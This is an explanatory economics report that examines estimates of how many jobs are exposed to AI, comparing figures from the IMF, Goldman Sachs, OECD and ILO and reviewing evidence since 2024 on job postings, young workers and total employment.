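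Displaced workers may also find jobs elsewhere. Briggs expects the economy to reabsorb all 15 million, and points out that the United States creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. A 5% rise in job creation would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over the decade. On the same podcast, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu objected that no law of economics makes job creation match destruction. He said that job creation had not kept up for American workers without a college degree since 1980. But he expects AI to cause net losses of less than 2% to 4% within five years.

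### Which comparisons hold up?

| Source | Year | Region | Technology | Unit counted | Cutoff | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cazzaniga and colleagues (IMF) | 2024 | World | AI | Workers | Occupation above the median AIOE score | 40% |
| Hatzius and colleagues (Goldman Sachs) | 2023 | World | Generative AI | Work, as full-time jobs | Tasks up to difficulty 4 of 7 | 300 million |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 2023 | US | Generative AI | Work | Tasks up to difficulty 4 of 7 | 25% |
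| Hatzius and colleagues | 2023 | US | Generative AI | Jobs | At least half of tasks | 7% |
| OECD | 2023 | Member countries | All automation | Workers | More than 25 of 100 easily automated skills and abilities | 27% |
| OECD | 2024 | Member countries | Generative AI | Workers | At least 20% of tasks done in half the time | About 25% |
| ILO | 2025 | World | Generative AI | Workers | Some exposure | 25% |
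| ILO | 2025 | World | Generative AI | Workers | Highest category | About 3% |
| Svanberg and colleagues | 2024 | US | Computer vision | Jobs | At least one exposed task | 36% |
| Svanberg and colleagues | 2024 | US | Computer vision | Jobs | At least one task that pays to automate | 8% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | US | AI | Displaced workers | None; assumes full adoption | 6–7% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | US | AI | Displaced workers | None; assumes full adoption | 9% |

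Four of these numbers lie between 25% and 27%, but they don't confirm one another because they don't all measure the same thing. Goldman's 25% is a share of work, the ILO's is a share of workers, and the OECD's 27% includes robots and other machinery. Only the OECD's figure for generative AI and the ILO's 34% for high-income countries are closely comparable. Both count workers in broadly similar economies, though with different cutoffs for exposure.

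Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. The ILO's 25% and 3% come from the same index, as do the 36% and 8% for computer vision. The ILO and the IMF both find that exposure rises with a country's income, but their exposure levels are not comparable because the IMF's level depends on the median. Goldman's 6–7% and 9% are estimates of the same outcome by different methods, so they don't show a worsening trend.

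The IMF's 60% for advanced economies and the OECD's 27% are the least comparable pair, because the jobs in the OECD's figure are not a subset of those in the IMF's. Low-paid workers tend to score higher on older automation measures, and better-paid workers on newer AI measures. The ILO research brief *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) reports a correlation with wages of −0.56 for a well-known automation index published in 2017 and +0.54 for an early AI index by Felten and colleagues.

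Pizzinelli and colleagues also found a negative correlation between AIOE and their reconstruction of Goldman's measure, which would mean the two measures rank occupations in roughly opposite orders. But they worked from Goldman's published description, without its data or code, and urged caution. Their reconstruction may well be wrong, because Goldman's own results, much like AIOE's, put office and legal work at the top and construction and maintenance near the bottom.

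In a brief published in February 2026, the ILO also criticized all these measures for assuming that today's tasks will continue to exist. Word processors put typewriter mechanics out of work by making typewriters unnecessary. Scoring how well a machine could do the mechanics' own tasks would not have predicted this. The ILO's researchers conclude that governments should treat exposure scores as "early warning indicators" of where work may change, not as forecasts of job losses, and should read them alongside data on employment, wages and actual AI use.

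## What has happened in the labor market since the claim?

The 40% figure is the share of jobs in occupations classed as exposed to AI, so employment data can't prove it wrong. The 2024 note also contains testable predictions. Cazzaniga and colleagues wrote that labor demand and wage growth could weaken in exposed occupations with low complementarity, where workers have little protection from replacement. They expected advanced economies to feel the effects sooner than poorer ones, and older workers to have the most trouble adapting.

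The authors hedged these predictions with "may" and "could" and gave no dates. They also allowed that demand might fall in some high-complementarity occupations if AI made each worker much more productive. Their most distinctive prediction is that exposed jobs with low complementarity will do worse than exposed jobs with high complementarity. Most evidence since 2024 compares more exposed occupations with less exposed ones without separating these two groups, so it tests only part of what they predicted.

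### Has demand for exposed occupations weakened?

On 15 October 2026 Georgieva wrote that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market." In the same post she cited IMF research finding that employer demand in Asia and the Pacific had "declined about 10 percent in highly AI-exposed occupations." Both statements can be true because the 10 percent figure covers only one group of occupations in one region.

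The research is a chapter of the IMF's October 2026 regional outlook for Asia and the Pacific. Lee (2026) describes its design in *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서*, an article on the Korean site Prism Agenda. The IMF's economists collected about 40 million online job postings from 19 economies, month by month up to April 2026. They compared postings for more and less exposed occupations within the same country, industry and month, so a slump in a whole industry would not distort the result. They also controlled for how easily people can do each job from home. Their exposure scores come from the 2023 working paper by Pizzinelli and colleagues, which also supplied the method behind the 40% figure.

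Postings for more exposed and less exposed occupations moved almost together until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A gap became visible in 2024 and 2025 and reached nearly 10%. That 10% is relative to less exposed occupations, as webindia123's *AI reshapes labour demand across Asia, posing challenges for job creation* (2026) makes clear, although Georgieva's phrase sounds like an absolute fall. If postings had risen by 20% for less exposed occupations and by 8% for exposed ones, the exposed group would have fallen 10% behind (1.08 ÷ 1.20 = 0.90) even though its postings had increased.

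Postings also cover only new openings. If openings shrink by a tenth, employment falls slowly, as people leave and employers don't replace all of them. Georgieva's "no apparent impact" is therefore defensible as a description of how many people have jobs, but too strong for the job market as a whole, which includes people looking for work.

The gap has since stopped widening, though AI has kept improving. The IMF's economists compared it with the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, which evaluates AI models. According to Lee, the gap appeared around the time AI could handle tasks that take a person about an hour, and it did not grow once AI could handle a day's work. The economists point to new demand for skills such as building AI agents. About 6% of firms ask for AI skills in their postings, and these firms have increased hiring faster than others, even in highly exposed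 occupations. That doesn't prove AI led them to hire, because firms that are already growing may be more willing to try new tools. The IMF judged that weaker demand for exposed occupations had so far outweighed the new opportunities.

Lee cautions that interest rates were high and growth was slow in 2024 and 2025, so AI may not explain the whole gap. Lee also notes that online postings miss informal work, many small employers and people who find jobs through acquaintances. In one of the IMF's three scenarios, the effects of AI appear all at once in the next recession. Goldman's economists found a similar pattern in earlier losses of routine jobs.

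The closest test of the prediction about complementarity also comes from the IMF. In a staff note published in January, *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the new skills that employers ask for. The note reports that vacancies requiring AI skills offer higher wages, but that the spread of these skills goes with lower employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity. Readers of the 2024 note would expect this pattern. However, the finding is only an association, and it is not independent confirmation, because four of the eight authors also wrote the 2024 note.

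### One in ten jobs, or one in ten vacancies?

Georgieva misstated a figure at Davos when she said that AI already enhances one in ten jobs in advanced economies. The figure almost certainly comes from the January note, in which Jaumotte and colleagues counted vacancies rather than jobs. They found that employers ask for at least one new skill in about a tenth of vacancies in advanced economies and about half that share in emerging markets.

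Nine days before Davos, Georgieva (2026) described the finding correctly in *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work*, referring to "one in 10 job postings in advanced economies." At Davos she spoke of jobs instead of postings and described demand for a new skill as enhancement by AI. Many of the new skills involve information technology or AI, but a posting can require a new skill that has nothing to do with AI. Postings also don't show whether AI has improved the work of people who already have jobs.

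### Did advanced economies feel it first?

This prediction is hard to check because most detailed studies cover rich countries. The Asian data fit it loosely. Lee reports that the effect still looks small in the region's low-income countries, but warns that this could be because AI has spread less there or because online job postings cover less of the labor market.

The IMF's regional chapter also gives reason to doubt that low exposure gives poorer countries more time to adapt. India, Indonesia and the Philippines need to create many jobs for growing populations, and those jobs are more exposed to AI than their current ones. Factories need fewer workers than they once did, and the main alternative is office and service work, where AI is strongest. In the Philippines, about 70% of graduates already do work that doesn't require a degree. A country with low exposure today can therefore still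 lose part of its route to better-paid work.

The index cannot support Georgieva's reported remark that poorer countries are less exposed because they adopt AI more slowly. Two countries with the same mix of occupations would get the same score even if everyone in one used AI and no one in the other did.

Slower adoption is a good reason to expect later effects, which may be what Georgieva meant. She wrote in her October post that advanced economies are "three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries." For a July 2026 brief on Southeast Asia, the ILO assessed exposure and adoption as separate indicators, which avoids confusing the two.

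### Are young workers losing out?

In 2024 Cazzaniga and colleagues thought younger workers might be better able to use new opportunities, while older workers might struggle to retrain or find another job. By 2026 Georgieva was warning that AI would hit the young first. The best-known evidence for her later view comes from "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a 2025 working paper by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen.

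A study of records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for many American employers, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% since November 2022 relative to workers of the same age in the least exposed ones. This estimate accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm. Changes in pay differed little by age or exposure.

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, accept that young workers are struggling but blame interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which has a commercial interest in the answer. Their main objection is that the decline began too early:

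| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The US Federal Reserve starts raising interest rates |
| March–April 2022 | Job postings in the most exposed fifth of US occupations peak |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases the interface that lets firms build ChatGPT's technology into their own software |
| June 2023 | Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers has already happened |
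| August 2023 | OpenAI launches a version of ChatGPT for large businesses |

The postings come from a database of more than 238 million US job advertisements. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider it implausible that firms across the economy could have replaced junior staff within six months of ChatGPT's release. In late 2023 fewer than 6% of businesses with at least 250 employees reported using AI to produce goods or services.

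Second, they argue that a hiring freeze that applies equally to all ages can look as if it targets young workers. If an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65 and goes a year without hiring or laying off anyone, its 22–25 group shrinks from 400 to 300, a fall of 25%, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them. Job postings support this reading, since those for junior and senior roles in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, and the junior ones stabilized sooner.

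Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that interest rates could explain why the freeze affected exposed occupations more than others. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations work in information, finance or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. These industries are sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. Job postings for exposed occupations also fell more sharply in the slowdown of early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

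The critique is convincing about the start of the decline but less so about the rest. More than half of the fall in the two occupations came after June 2023, when firms had better tools. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors also allow for firm-wide shocks, but this removes only some of the effect of interest rates, because a firm under pressure may stop hiring programmers before it stops hiring cleaners. The Asian postings fit an AI explanation better than the American ones, since the gap in Asia opened only in 2024 and 2025.

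A Bank of Korea study shows a similar split between age groups. According to Lee, it found that jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 fell by 211,000 between July 2022 and July 2025, with 98.6% of the loss in industries highly exposed to AI. Over the same period, jobs held by people in their fifties rose by 209,000. Korean experts have disputed both the measurement and the claim that AI was the cause, and South Korea's young population is shrinking regardless of AI.

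None of this directly refutes the 2024 prediction about older workers, which concerned people who lose a job and need another. Weaker hiring mainly hurts people who don't yet have a job. Cazzaniga and colleagues cited similar evidence in a footnote to the 2024 note, from research that found routine jobs in the United States had declined over a long period mostly because fewer unemployed and inactive people moved into them. They took this as a sign that automation had affected job seekers more than current workers. They also cited a British study in which older women without degrees moved from routine work into better-paid jobs, while younger women moved into lower-paid manual ones.

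If employers begin to lay people off, the ability to change occupation will matter more. The 2024 note reported that 27% to 30% of British workers and 38% to 44% of Brazilian workers changed occupation in a year, depending on education. The IMF's Asian chapter puts the figure at about 5%, but the two studies may define a change of occupation differently, so the gap could be misleading. The chapter also reports no visible movement toward less exposed occupations, which suggests that few Asian workers have so far adapted by leaving exposed ones.

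### Has AI changed total employment?

Studies of whole labor markets have mostly found little or no effect from AI. A 2025 analysis by Martha Gimbel and colleagues for the Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale University, found no discernible break in US employment trends since ChatGPT's release. But a change in a small group can easily go unnoticed in such data. If young workers in the most exposed occupations made up 2% of the workforce, a 16% fall in their number would lower total employment by only about 0.3%.

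In 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used detailed Danish records to estimate AI's effect on individual earnings and hours. Iscenko and Curto Millet describe the estimates as "precise zeros," meaning that the data were good enough to rule out all but small effects. Workplaces that adopted AI did not create or destroy jobs at an unusual rate. Employment of early-career workers did fall, as in the American payroll data, but comparing changes over time indicated that AI was not responsible. Humlum and Vestergaard revised the paper in March 2026 and changed its title from "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" to "Still Waters, Rapid Currents."

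A study by Dominski and Lee found evidence to the contrary. They scored US occupations on their exposure to successive stages of AI, up to AI agents, and linked the scores to the government's monthly household survey. Lund and colleagues report that between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25, a 10-point increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points and 0.31 fewer hours in the main job. US job postings had already begun to fall before this period, so the objection about interest rates applies here too.

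In October 2026 a study of European countries produced a mixed result, and its authors warn against reading it as evidence of job losses. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, examined a popular OECD index based on data from the networking site LinkedIn. In simplified form, the index is:

AI hiring index = growth in hiring of people with AI skills − growth in all hiring

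When the index was one standard deviation higher, a country's employment growth was about 0.5 percentage points lower. But the index rises by 5 points if AI hiring grows by 5% while total hiring stays flat, and also if AI hiring stays flat while total hiring falls by 5%. In the second case, employment growth weakens because employers are hiring fewer people, so it would fall as the index rises even if AI had replaced no one. Readers can't tell from the published index which case applies, and more data of the same kind would not help.

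The statistical result is also fragile. It comes from 24 countries between 2019 and 2024, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.97 to +0.02. Leaving out Türkiye shrinks the estimate from −0.47 to −0.35, while leaving out Estonia enlarges it to −0.73. In a second panel of 26 countries from 2021 to 2025, the association disappears when 2021 is left out, the year the European Union redesigned its labor force survey.

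Bertamini and colleagues also compared occupations and found that employment growth in exposed occupations tended to be relatively weaker where the AI hiring index was higher, but most versions of this result were not statistically significant. Overall, employment grew faster in more exposed occupations than in less exposed ones in both periods they compared.

They are equally cautious about reading the data as good news. The study could reliably detect only effects 1.8 to 4.5 times as large as the one it estimated, so AI could have reduced employment without the study detecting it. Total employment can also stay level while some people lose their jobs and others find new ones, or while hours and wages fall.
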